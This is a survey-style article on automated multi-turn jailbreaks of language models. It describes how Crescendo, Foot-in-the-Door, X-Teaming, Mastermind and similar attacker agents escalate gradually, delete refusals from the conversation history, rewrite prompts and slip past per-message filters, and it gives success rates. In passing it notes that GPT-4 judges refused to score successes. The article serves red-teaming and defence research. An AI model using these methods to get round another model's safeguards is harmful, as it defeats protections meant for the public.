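# Automated multi-turn jailbreak attacks and conversational attacker agents

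## What a multi-turn jailbreak is

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attack that uses several messages to get a large language model to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. The attacker leads up to the answer through a conversation in which no single message need look harmful. People can do this by hand, but most of the research concerns automated attacks, in which a program, often a second language model, writes the attacker's messages. In *SoK*, a structured survey of the literature up to August 2026, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found 45 distinct methods, only one of which relied on human attackers.

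### Refusals and how attackers get round them

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for weapon recipes or hate propaganda. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's replies and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model then tends to refuse such requests, but it can still produce much of what it was trained to withhold. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) argue that this gap between what a model can do and what it is allowed to do gives attackers an opening. They call any method that circumvents the safety protocols a jailbreak. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also covers attackers who modify the model's weights (the numbers set in training). Multi-turn attacks don't change the weights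 and work only through what the attacker writes.

Developers rarely rely on refusal alone. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how they also filter a released model's inputs and outputs. Many of these are per-message filters, classifiers that see one message or reply without the surrounding conversation. A conversation-level monitor judges the dialogue so far. Either can also mistakenly block legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

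Most of this work assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text and read the replies, as any customer can. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this capability *query access*. The attacker cannot see the model's weights, its internal activity, the developer's hidden instructions or the safety classifiers running beside it. The threat is broad because anyone with an account has this access.

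### The conversation history

Each time a user writes to a chat model, software sends the model the whole dialogue so far, including its own earlier replies, because the model doesn't retain the conversation between messages. The model then responds to all of that text. In a consumer app, the company's software assembles the text. Through an API, the interface by which other programs call the model, the customer usually does. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless by default, so developers send the full history with every request, and they may write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves. OpenAI also calls each text request "independent and stateless", and its reference pages describe messages with the assistant's label as "presumed" to have come from the model.

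An attacker can change the conversation history in ways that are impossible in a conversation between people. If the target model (the model under attack) refuses a message, the attacker can delete both the message and the refusal and try another message. This is called backtracking, and the target then answers as though it had never refused. An attacker can also discard the history and start over, copy it and continue each copy differently, or insert replies that the model never gave.

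Russinovich and Salem treat this reliance on client-supplied history as a design flaw and propose two fixes. A provider could keep the history on its own servers, which would take considerable storage, or sign each history cryptographically so that it could detect any later change. Neither fix helps with a model whose weights the attacker holds, unless the developer builds the signature check into the model itself.

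Providers have since moved some way in this direction. OpenAI offers conversations stored on its servers, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but developers can still send their own histories. Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation also reject a "prefill", an opening that the customer writes for the model's next reply. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's newest models send their reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and that the API returns an error if the customer sends it back with altered earlier messages. Anthropic introduced this check to stop distillation, the unauthorised training of another model on Claude's reasoning, not to stop jailbreaks. Developers can choose to have the reasoning dropped and continue with the edited history. Backtracking would probably work even against a strict version of the check, because Anthropic ties each piece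 of reasoning only to what came before it. Deleting the last exchange therefore leaves the remaining reasoning and the messages before it unchanged.

### Invented dialogues

Fabricating earlier replies is different from a multi-turn jailbreak, although the two can look alike. In *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), the attacker puts a made-up exchange inside a single prompt, formatted so that the model reads it as earlier conversation. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Customers with API access can set the earlier replies directly, so they don't need to disguise them this way.

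Li and colleagues exclude such prompts from their survey. They define a multi-turn jailbreak as one that involves at least two attacker messages with the target's actual replies, or several conversations that the attacker coordinates towards one goal. The distinction matters for defence because signing the target's replies would largely prevent forged histories, but it would not detect a true multi-turn attack, in which the target wrote every reply in the record. The problem in that case is the direction of the conversation. An attack that uses backtracking is closer to a multi-turn attack because the replies in the record are real, although the record is incomplete.

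### The attack loop

The attacks differ a good deal in their machinery, but one loop describes nearly all of them. The version here follows Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark that reruns published attacks under equal conditions. Call the harmful objective x. A turn is one attacker message and the reply to it. At turn t:

1. The attacker sends a message q_t. In an automated attack an attacker model writes it, working from the objective, a strategy, the conversation so far and any earlier scores.
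2. The target model M gives a reply r_t, which depends on the message and on the history H_(t−1), the list of all earlier message-and-reply pairs. In symbols, r_t ~ M(· | q_t, H_(t−1)). The tilde means that the model draws its reply from a range of possible ones, so the same message can meet a refusal once and an answer the next time. The new pair then joins the history: H_t = H_(t−1) ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}.
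3. A judge, usually another language model, compares the reply with the objective and returns a score e_t. Some judges give a yes or no, others a grade. Some read only r_t and others the whole of H_t.
4. The attacker chooses what to do next: advance to turn t+1, retry the current turn with a reworded message, restart from the beginning or an earlier point, or stop.

Suppose the objective is a rant full of swearing and the judge grades replies from 1 to 5. The attacker opens with a harmless question, the judge grades the reply 1, and the attacker continues. Two turns later the target refuses. The attacker deletes that exchange and rewords its message. The judge grades the new reply 4, and the attack stops. The sequence of turns is called the trajectory.

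The strategy is the high-level plan behind the messages, such as a framing, a persona, or an order of topics. Zhang and colleagues separate it from the writing of the messages because an attack can have a good plan and clumsy wording, or the reverse. They also distinguish open-loop attackers, which write all their messages in advance, from closed-loop attackers, which write each message after reading the last reply. Of the five attacks they compare, three plan their messages in advance and two write them as they go. But the three that plan ahead also rework messages that fail, so they are not purely open-loop.

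Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the score e_t reaches a threshold τ at some turn t ≤ N, where N is the maximum number of turns. In their experiments, GPT-4o judged replies on a scale from 1 to 5, with τ = 4 and a limit of seven or ten turns in the runs for which they report one. Besides the turn limit, an attacker's budget may include retries at each turn, restarts and a cap on total messages to the target.

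Results are usually summarised by the attack success rate, or ASR. Most multi-turn papers report it as the share of harmful objectives that the attacker achieved at least once within the budget. Some report the share of attempts that succeeded, which can be much lower. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts at each objective achieves 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, of the objectives. A per-objective rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives both for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

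For multi-turn tests, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safety system, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker must complete a harmful task. The survey does not compare success rates across published studies because the studies differ on such points.

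Researchers share some lists of objectives. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 alongside an attack that optimises a string of text to append to a prompt. HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, is a larger framework for automated red teaming (attacking a system to test it). Multi-turn studies often use a standard subset of 159 of its harmful behaviours.

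### Four ways to organise harmful intent

Attackers using the same loop can hide harmful intent in different places. Li and colleagues classify methods by where the attacker places that intent and by how much a defender must see to detect it. They distinguish three levels of observation: a single message and its reply, a whole session, and several linked sessions or branches.

**Dialogue escalation** relies on the content of the messages. The attacker moves in small steps from an innocent opening to the forbidden request, so that each request seems a reasonable continuation of what the target has already said. Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, works this way, as does Foot-in-the-Door, named after the salesman's technique of winning a small agreement first. Li and colleagues also include decomposition within one conversation, where the attacker splits a harmful task into questions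 that each look harmless and combines the answers. A defender generally has to read the whole session to detect these attacks.

In **strategy refinement**, the attacker keeps the same objective but selects or revises its plan for reaching it. The simplest methods follow a schedule that a person wrote beforehand. Others treat the choice of strategy as a search problem and use the judge's score to pick the next option. The most elaborate use a language model to read the target's reply, work out why the last approach failed and write a new plan. Detecting most of these attacks also requires looking at the whole session, but Li and colleagues rate six methods, all of which combine escalation with strategy refinement, as detectable from a single message. This is probably because some of them become openly more direct as the conversation continues, or disguise requests with a fixed formula.

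With **trajectory branching**, the attacker runs several versions of a conversation and uses what happens in one to guide the others. Tempest, for example, expands many branches at once and shares any sign of partial compliance across them. Running the same attack five times is not branching, because no information passes between the runs. Any one branch may look like an ordinary chat, so a defender has to recognise that the branches belong together to see the pattern.

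In **session splitting**, the attacker divides the objective into pieces, puts each piece to the target in an isolated conversation, and combines the answers elsewhere. Wahréus and colleagues did this with malicious programs, splitting them into functions and assembling the answers into code. No single conversation contains the whole harmful objective, so only a monitor that links sessions can detect it.

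A method can combine escalation, strategy refinement, branching and splitting the task across sessions. Li and colleagues label 33 of the 45 methods as using more than one of these. Crescendo both escalates and refines its strategy, and Tempest refines and branches. Most methods use a single conversation, while eight branch and only three split the task across sessions. On visibility, the survey places 6 methods at the message level, 28 at the session level and 11 across sessions. These labels are judgements from reading the papers, and the two reviewers at first disagreed on five methods. Li and colleagues tested escalation and strategy refinement in controlled experiments, but they analysed branching and splitting without experiments because they lacked suitable code.

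They conclude that safeguards confined to single messages are structurally insufficient. That claim is about detecting intent, and it needs qualifying because their message level includes the target's reply. An escalating dialogue usually ends in a reply that contains the forbidden material, and a judge that reads only that reply can often score it as a success. An output filter could in principle recognise and block the same reply, however innocent the questions looked, but it could not give warning several turns earlier. If the attacker splits the request into pieces and combines the answers outside the conversation, there may be no harmful reply for the filter to block.

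## Crescendo: automated gradual escalation

Crescendo is an escalation attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft made public in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Other researchers still compare newer methods against it. The attacker begins with a general question about the subject, then asks the target model to expand, rewrite or sharpen what it has just written. The paper's title is an example of such a request. The attacker rarely has to name the forbidden content, because the model's last reply already contains it and the attacker can refer to it as "that" or "it".

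The researchers think the attack works because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They compare this to a salesman getting a foot in the door. They also expected the attack to be hard to filter because its messages look like ordinary questions. Most jailbreak prompts of the time contained a recognisable trick, such as a role-play script or a string of odd characters, which developers could train an input filter to block once they had seen it.

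The researchers first ran the attack by hand on seven chat systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions of Gemini and two of Claude. They made at most four attempts at each of ten tasks, which ranged from a profane rant about inflation to a recipe for an illegal drug. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task, failing only to get the drug recipe from Gemini Ultra. In two cases on Gemini Pro, an output filter blocked the finished reply, so they confirmed the success through the API, which didn't have that filter. When a model refused a message, they usually edited it with the chat page's edit button and sent it again, which is a simple, manual form of backtracking. Where a page had no such button, they started a new chat.

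### The profanity example

Russinovich and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA-2 70b to study what the earlier messages contribute. Its weights are public, so researchers can read the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Three messages were enough to get a paragraph containing the f-word. The researchers asked for a short history of English profanity (message A), then a short history of the f-word (message B), and then whether the model could write a paragraph "using it" (message C).

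LLaMA-2 usually began refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers measured success by the probability that the first word of the reply was "Sure". They also tried a variant, C′, which differs from C only in asking for a paragraph "using the f-word".

| Final message | Messages before it | Probability that the reply to the final message opens with "Sure" |
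|---|---|---|
| B | none | 36.2% |
| B | A | 99.99% |
| C | B only | 17.3% |
| C | A and B | 99.9% |
| C′ | A and B | under 1% |

The same message can thus go from a probable refusal to near-certain compliance because of what came before it. In the last two rows, the history is identical and the two requests amount to the same thing, yet one almost always gets a "Sure" and the other almost never does. The accumulated conversation worked only when the final message avoided the word that safety training had presumably taught the model to react to, so it had not simply switched off that training.

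In a further test, the researchers cut the reply before message C and restored it one sentence at a time. The probability of "Sure" rose as the text grew. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still reached 100% without it, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. The rise faltered only where the model's own text contained a reminder of the nature of the task, such as that the word is controversial. In *Crescendo* (2025), a shorter retelling for systems engineers, Russinovich and Salem conclude that the attack builds a context in which the forbidden output feels like "a natural continuation".

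One mild example is weak evidence for that. The percentages are probabilities of an opening word, and nobody judged whether full replies fulfilled the request. LLaMA-2 also looks overcautious here, since it would probably refuse message B on its own, even though B only asks for word history found in any dictionary. Getting past that sort of caution may be much easier than getting past a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. The figures could also change with a different model, topic or wording.

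The experiment also leaves open whether it matters who wrote the earlier text, since LLaMA-2 wrote the replies in every condition. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, took up that question with five Crescendo conversations that they had carried out by hand against a hardened version of Llama-3-8B. They pasted each conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The attack generally still worked. (It is no shortcut for an attacker, who would have to write those replies first.)

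They also trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether it was representing a text as harmful or benign. The final answer scored almost the same in both formats. When they hid the earlier replies from the model, the classifier scored the answer as clearly more harmful in some conversations. The score barely changed in others, where the attacker's wording probably had most of the effect. They caution that the classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. Still, the original account, in which the model is led by its own replies, seems half right. The content of those replies can help the attack, but labeling them as the model's appears to make very little difference.

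### How Crescendomation works

Crescendomation is the tool that automates the attack. In the published experiments GPT-4 played the attacker model and all the judges. The attacker model works from a long set of instructions that explain what a Crescendo attack is and include examples of successful ones. The tool keeps two histories. One is the conversation it sends to the target, and the other is a private record for the attacker model. A single run goes as follows:

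1. Both histories start empty, and a counter of refusals starts at zero.
2. The attacker model reads the task, its private history and the target's last reply. It writes the next message, along with a summary of that reply.
3. The tool adds the message to both histories and sends the target its conversation so far. The target replies.
4. A refusal judge decides whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, and if the counter is below ten, the tool deletes the message from the target's history, raises the counter by one and goes back to step 2.
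5. If there was no refusal, the reply joins the target's history. A judge compares it with the task and returns a verdict of success or failure, a percentage for how far the reply fulfils the task, and a written reason.
6. A secondary judge reads that reason and can overturn the verdict. The result and the summary go into the attacker's private history, and the loop returns to step 2.

Each run ends when the judges detect success or after ten rounds. The tool then starts a new run with empty histories, for ten independent runs in total.

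The two histories contain different questions after the first refusal. The target's copy has only the questions it answered, while the attacker's copy also keeps the deleted messages, marked as refused or filtered, so the attacker model can avoid repeating them. The attacker's copy stores summaries instead of full replies, presumably to keep the record short.

The published pseudocode is ambiguous about whether refused messages count toward the ten-round limit. Read literally, it counts them, in which case the limit of ten deletions would have no effect. But the researchers also tested settings with ten rounds and twenty deletions, which makes sense only if the tool counts the two separately. Microsoft has since released the attack in PyRIT, its open-source red-teaming toolkit, which has separate limits for turns and backtracks, each ten by default. If the limits are separate, ten runs give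 the attacker up to a hundred answered messages per task and as many refused ones.

The secondary judge was added because GPT-4, as the primary judge, sometimes acknowledged that a reply accomplished the task but declined to mark it as a success because doing so would violate its own safety rules. A second call to GPT-4, which checked only for this kind of faulty reasoning, corrected many of these false negatives. The secondary judge also made mistakes, though fewer, and the researchers checked the highest-scoring replies by hand to catch false positives. The attacker model also refused at times to write attacks.

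To test how much deletions help, the researchers ran their 15 tasks against GPT-4 with zero, five and ten deletions allowed. The effect varied by task. A political misinformation task succeeded in every run with no deletions, while an extremist manifesto was hard to obtain without them. Doubling the rounds to twenty only partly made up for the lack of deletions.

Russinovich and colleagues list the smallest number of turns that any successful run took for each of the 15 tasks on five models. In 13 of those 75 combinations, at least one run succeeded with its opening message, and most of these were misinformation tasks. A success rate for a multi-turn attack can therefore include some objectives that a single well-worded question would have achieved. Other tasks were harder. Getting one explicit story from Claude 3 took at least ten turns, and the automated attack never succeeded on two tasks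 against LLaMA-2 70b, although the researchers had succeeded on one of these by hand.

They also tested the attack without adaptation, by taking messages that had worked on one model and sending them unchanged to another. Some of the messages made little sense because they referred to replies the new model had not given. The replayed attacks still succeeded on most tasks, though less often than fresh ones, and on the two hardest tasks the success rate fell nearly to zero.

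### Results in 2024

The main comparison tested Crescendo against four other methods on 50 tasks from AdvBench. PAIR has an attacker model repeatedly rewrite a single prompt, using the target's replies as feedback. Many-shot jailbreaking fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The Contextual Interaction Attack (CIA) writes all its lead-up questions before seeing any reply. Chain of Attack also runs over several turns. All five methods were judged by the same procedure.

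Russinovich and colleagues report success both per attempt (the average rate) and per task (at least once in the attempts allowed).

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| CIA | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
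| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Crescendo came first on every measure. The abstract gives a gain of 29 to 61% on GPT-4, which is the difference in success rate divided by Crescendo's own rate. In percentage points, its lead in average success rate is 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. Several rivals come close on the share of tasks where at least one attempt succeeded, as one would expect with ten attempts per task.

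Two of the rival methods were tested at a disadvantage. Chain of Attack ran once per task with its default settings, while the others had ten attempts, so its two rates are equal and its at-least-once rate is not comparable with theirs. Many-shot jailbreaking had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it with harmful examples from another dataset and used only 100 examples to fit GPT-4's context limit. A stronger implementation might have scored higher. GPT-4 also wrote the attacks, judged them and, in half the table, was the target.

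On 100 randomly chosen tasks from HarmBench, again against GPT-4, Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2% and succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks. The figures for many-shot jailbreaking were 38.9% and 70%. The researchers then completed the remaining nine tasks by hand, so the technique can work where the automated tool fails. They also tested two defences that wrap each user message in a reminder to behave responsibly. Both lowered the success rate on the harder tasks but did little against misinformation.

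These are 2024 results, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models. Newer models can be much more resistant. When Zhang and colleagues reran Crescendo for their benchmark, it achieved 24.1% of objectives on GPT-5, against 74.2% on GPT-4o. Smaller open-weight models have been less resistant. For *PSYCHOPASS* (2026), a study of the shape of attack conversations, Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo runs against four such models, and 69.6% succeeded. The successful runs averaged 3.3 turns. The attacker was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model limited to eight turns and two deletions, so the attack no longer needs a GPT-4-class model to write its messages.

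Training against single-prompt jailbreaks seems to offer little protection against Crescendo. Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT to run Crescendo twenty times on each of ten objectives. It succeeded in 64.2% of runs against Llama-3-8B and in 54.2% against a version with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for various single-prompt attacks not covered in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automatic scorer did not always agree with their own criteria for success, so the Crescendo figures are approximate, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 54.2% and 3.8%.

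### Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door

Two other attacks escalate in much the same way but steer the conversation differently. Chain of Attack, by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), relies on a measure of similarity in meaning. An attacker model first drafts several candidate sequences of up to five messages, and the tool picks one as a starting plan. After each reply r_t, a text-comparison model scores how close the reply is to the objective O, giving S(t) = SEM(O, r_t). The tool also sends the same message to the target with no history and scores that reply as S′(t). It then compares three numbers:

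- If S(t) > S(t−1) and S(t) > S′(t), the conversation is getting closer to the objective and the history is helping, so the attack moves on to the next turn.
- If S(t) < S(t−1) but S′(t) > S(t−1), the message would have done better without the history, so the attack deletes the last turn and steps back.
- In every other case the attacker model rewrites the current message, taking the last reply into account.

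A separate judge, GPT-3.5, decides whether the attack has succeeded, and the attack runs for at most 20 iterations. Crescendo backtracks only after a refusal, but Chain of Attack can backtrack even when the target has answered, if the answer drifted from the objective. This requires an extra message to the target at each step. Similarity is also a rough guide, because a reply that discusses a harmful subject to warn against it may score well.

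Feedback raised success rates in the published tests. On the 50 tasks, the full method succeeded on 68% with GPT-3.5 as the target and 28% with Llama-2-7b. Sending only the planned messages, without feedback, succeeded on 28% and 4%. PAIR reached 60% and 10% on the same models. Chain of Attack's results here differ from the 22% and 24% it scored in the Crescendo comparison, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues used weaker targets and a different judge.

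Foot-in-the-Door, or FITD, makes the escalation explicit. In *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), Weng, Jin and colleagues have an assistant model write twelve versions of the harmful request, each a little more harmful than the last, which the tool sends in order. If the target refuses one, the tool deletes it and examines the previous exchange. If the last accepted reply was evasive or hedged, the tool tells the target that its reply did not match the question and asks for a rewrite without warnings, a step called Re-Align. If that reply was satisfactory, the assistant model writes a "bridge" message whose harmfulness lies between the accepted and refused requests, and rewords it until the target answers. According to Weng and colleagues, an earlier attack of the same name, from Wang and colleagues' *Foot In The Door* (2024), splits a refused request into smaller ones but ignores what the target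 has already said.

Unlike Crescendo, FITD has the attacker send openly harmful messages as the levels rise. Crescendo's messages are meant to stay innocent throughout, while the harmful content builds up in the target's replies. FITD's messages should therefore be easier for a per-message filter to catch, but when Weng and colleagues put Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, in front of the targets, FITD still succeeded 78 to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

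Without a filter, and with three attempts per objective, FITD's success rate averaged 94% across seven models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and 91% on 80 HarmBench requests. On GPT-4o the rates were 88% and 84%. The repair steps mattered most on the more resistant models. With only the series of twelve requests and no repairs, the rate fell from 98% to 59% on Llama-3-8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama-3.1-8B. Weng and colleagues also found that the late, more harmful messages contributed more than the early ones, which bears on whether the slow build-up is necessary.

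The FITD paper did not test its attack against Crescendo, whose code was believed to be unavailable. Zhang and colleagues later ran the comparison with equal budgets and three judges who all had to agree. Crescendo beat FITD and Chain of Attack on all four models.

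## X-Teaming: attacker agents that plan, backtrack and change strategy

Crescendo, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door can all recover from a refusal, but each approaches an objective in only one way. When a Crescendo run fails, the tool starts a new conversation with the same instructions, whereas a human red-teamer would probably try a different pretext. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automates that behaviour with a system that writes many plans for one objective, adapts each plan during the conversation and switches to another plan when one fails.

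### The four agents

X-Teaming divides the attacker's work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Before the conversation starts, the planner (GPT-4o in the published experiments) writes 50 plans for each objective in five sets of ten, reading the earlier sets to avoid repeating itself. Each plan contains a persona for the attacker, a context that explains the persona's interest, an overall approach, and steps from a neutral topic to the objective. For the profanity task in the Crescendo paper, a plan might cast the attacker as a linguistics student and start with the history of swearing. The tool then picks ten of the 50 plans at random.

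The attacker, the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-32B, writes each message using the current step of the plan, the conversation so far and the scores of earlier replies. The verifier, also GPT-4o, grades every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance) and gives a reason. When a score falls, the prompt optimiser rewrites the message using TextGrad, a method in which a language model's written criticism of a text guides the next revision, much as gradients guide weight updates in training.

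The tool carries out one plan as follows:

1. The history starts empty and the previous score starts at zero.
2. The attacker writes a message for the current step, the target replies, and the verifier grades the reply.
3. A grade of 5 counts as success and ends the conversation.
4. If the grade is at least as high as the previous step's, the exchange joins the history and the attacker moves to the next step.
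5. If the grade is lower, the optimiser rewrites the message and the tool sends it again. After four rewrites without a recovery, the tool keeps the best attempt and moves on anyway.
6. If the steps run out while turns remain, the planner adds new ones in the light of the conversation. It keeps the persona and context and cannot alter the earlier steps.
7. After seven messages, rewrites included, the tool drops the plan and starts the next one with an empty history.

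The optimiser therefore reacts to a drop in the grade, not to refusals as such. If the target refuses the first message, the grade is 1, and every later refusal also gets a 1. Read literally, the algorithm would then continue to the end of the plan without rewriting anything. Rewrites also use up messages, and a step that uses all four rewrites leaves only two messages for the rest of the plan.

X-Teaming keeps only the best attempt at each step, which is a form of backtracking, but a refusal stays in the history if no rewrite does better. To change strategy, the planner can extend a plan that has run out, or the tool can switch to another plan. The failure doesn't inform the new plan, because the planner wrote all the plans before the first message.

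### X-Teaming's reported results

Rahman and colleagues ran the attack on the 159 standard HarmBench behaviours and counted an objective as achieved if any plan scored 5. They compared it with ActorAttack, the strongest earlier multi-turn attack with public code.

| Target model | Plans × turns allowed | X-Teaming, share of objectives | ActorAttack, share of objectives | Average plans X-Teaming needed when it succeeded |
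|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 × 7 | 94.3% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 × 7 | 87.4% | 42.1% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 × 7 | 98.1% | 68.6% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 × 7 | 85.5% | 79.0% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10 × 7 | 84.9% | 85.5% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 × 10 | 67.9% | 66.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 × 10 | 96.2% | not tested | 4.5 |

The paper's most striking result is a 96.2% attack success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for resisting single-prompt attacks. But X-Teaming could send each Claude model up to 500 messages per objective, compared with 70 for the other models. ActorAttack's usual budget is three conversations of up to five messages, so X-Teaming's 1.4-point lead on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with a message budget over thirty times as large. Several of the paper's figures for ActorAttack are identical to those that Ren, Li and colleagues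 (2024) published for their own attack in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, so Rahman and colleagues probably copied the figures instead of rerunning the attack. The current version of Ren and colleagues' paper gives 78.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would put ActorAttack ahead of X-Teaming on that model.

The verifier is another reason for caution, because the same model steers the attack and judges whether it succeeded. HarmBench's classifier agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 84.5% of the time on average, and Llama Guard 3 agreed 69.1% of the time. The attack stops at the first score of 5, so a single inflated score is enough to record a success, and a larger attack budget gives more chances for this error.

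Rahman and colleagues tested the system's components on a harder target, a Llama-3-8B model they had fine-tuned on SafeMTData, a set of safety dialogues built with ActorAttack. With ten plans, seven turns and no optimiser, the attack achieved 70.7% of objectives. Allowing the optimiser one rewrite raised this to 92.7%, and allowing two raised it to 97.6%. Forty plans without any rewriting also reached 97.6%. Using more plans can apparently substitute for rewriting messages, though it probably takes more messages.

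These percentages are consistent with a validation set of 41 objectives, where each objective is worth 2.4 points, and the results look noisy. Three or four rewrites gave 90.2%, which was worse than two. Eight turns without the optimiser gave 92.7%, which would mean a single extra turn added 22 points, but ten turns gave 87.8%. The sharp drop to 19.5% with only two turns is easier to trust.

### Earlier designs: GOAT, ActorAttack and Tempest

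X-Teaming combines ideas that earlier systems had tried separately. Its attacker reasons before each message, as Meta's GOAT does. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues gave a model trained to be helpful regardless of safety a list of seven known jailbreak techniques, such as wrapping a request in fiction or asking for a safe and an unsafe answer together. Before each message, the attacker model writes down what it observed in the last reply, how the conversation is progressing and which technique to use next. It can combine techniques or switch at any turn. GOAT uses no judge until the conversation ends, so it makes about a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. With five turns and ten attempts per objective, it achieved 97% of JailbreakBench's 100 objectives on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4 Turbo. GOAT beat Crescendo on all five targets,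 but both were limited to five messages, which probably hurt Crescendo more because it escalates slowly.

Planning came from ActorAttack, which Ren and colleagues now call ActorBreaker. The method draws on Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which explains events through networks of people and things. An attacker model lists "actors" connected with the harmful topic, such as historical figures, books or social movements, in six categories that include those who create, spread or regulate the harmful content. It picks one, works out a chain of topics from that actor to the objective, and writes all the messages in advance, inventing the target's likely replies. In an optional last step, the attacker rewords a message that the target refuses, or abandons the conversation if the target doesn't know the answer. With GPT-4o as attacker and judge, the method achieved an average of 72.7% of HarmBench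 objectives across five targets without this step and 81.2% with it, so most of the success came from the prepared script. It also achieved 60% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, where no other attack passed 14%. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that adding more actors helped less and less, while removing the chain of topics sharply reduced success on every target.

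*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025), which appeared a month before X-Teaming, searches several conversations at once. Zhou and Arel state in a footnote that an AI system made the main intellectual contribution. At each turn the attacker model writes several alternative messages for every open conversation, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 10. Any score above 0 counts as partial compliance, and a 10 is a success. Tempest shares what the target disclosed across all branches, then keeps the K branches with the highest running totals. With a limit of five turns and Mixtral-8x22B as attacker, it achieved 97% of JailbreakBench objectives on GPT-4 and 92% on Llama-3.1-70B. Zhou and Arel call this a single attempt, but it took around 50 messages. In their comparison, GOAT reached 46.6% on GPT-4 with one attempt and 87.9% with ten, which took 60 messages, so Tempest leads by about nine points when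 the number of messages is similar. Tempest's rate fell to 41% with one branch instead of five, but part of that drop must come from sending fewer messages, not from losing the exchange of information between branches.

### Mastermind: remembering what worked

X-Teaming starts from scratch on every objective, so a plan that succeeds on one doesn't help with the next. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) present Mastermind, which stores successful approaches for reuse. They also separate planning from execution more strictly than X-Teaming does, because they think attackers that work turn by turn tend to drift into harmless side topics.

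Their planner writes a sequence of steps, each with an instruction and a description of the expected reply. An executor turns each step into a message. A controller then compares the actual reply with the expected one and chooses whether to proceed, have the executor reword the message, or abandon the plan after too many failed rewordings. A reworded message replaces the failed one in the target's history. This is a more specific reason to retry than the fall in score that X-Teaming uses, because a harmless reply can be exactly what an early step needs.

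Mastermind builds its library of strategies before it attacks the test set, by practising on Llama 3.3 70B with 200 requests that a commercial model generated. The planner reads each failed conversation and revises the plan. After a successful conversation, a fourth agent, the distiller, writes a general description of the approach that leaves out the subject matter. The distiller then groups similar strategies and merges duplicates until the number of strategies stabilises.

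For a new objective, the tool looks up strategies that worked on similar requests and searches for a good combination. Each combination is a list of yes-or-no choices x ∈ {0,1}^N, where N is the size of the library and x_k = 1 means the planner should use strategy k. The tool tests a combination by running a whole conversation and scores it by the highest score the judge gives any reply. A genetic algorithm then favours the best combinations, mixes pairs of them and flips a few choices at random. Failed conversations therefore influence what the attacker tries next, unlike in X-Teaming.

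Li, He and colleagues compared Mastermind with four other attacks on 15 targets, using 200 HarmBench behaviours, ten turns per conversation and GPT-4o as judge. Mastermind had an average success rate of 87%, against 70% for X-Teaming, 37% for Crescendo and 31% for ActorAttack. GPT-5 was the most resistant target, with success rates of 60% for Mastermind and 44% for X-Teaming. Each combination the search tries requires another conversation, so Mastermind uses more turns in total than the ten-turn limit suggests.

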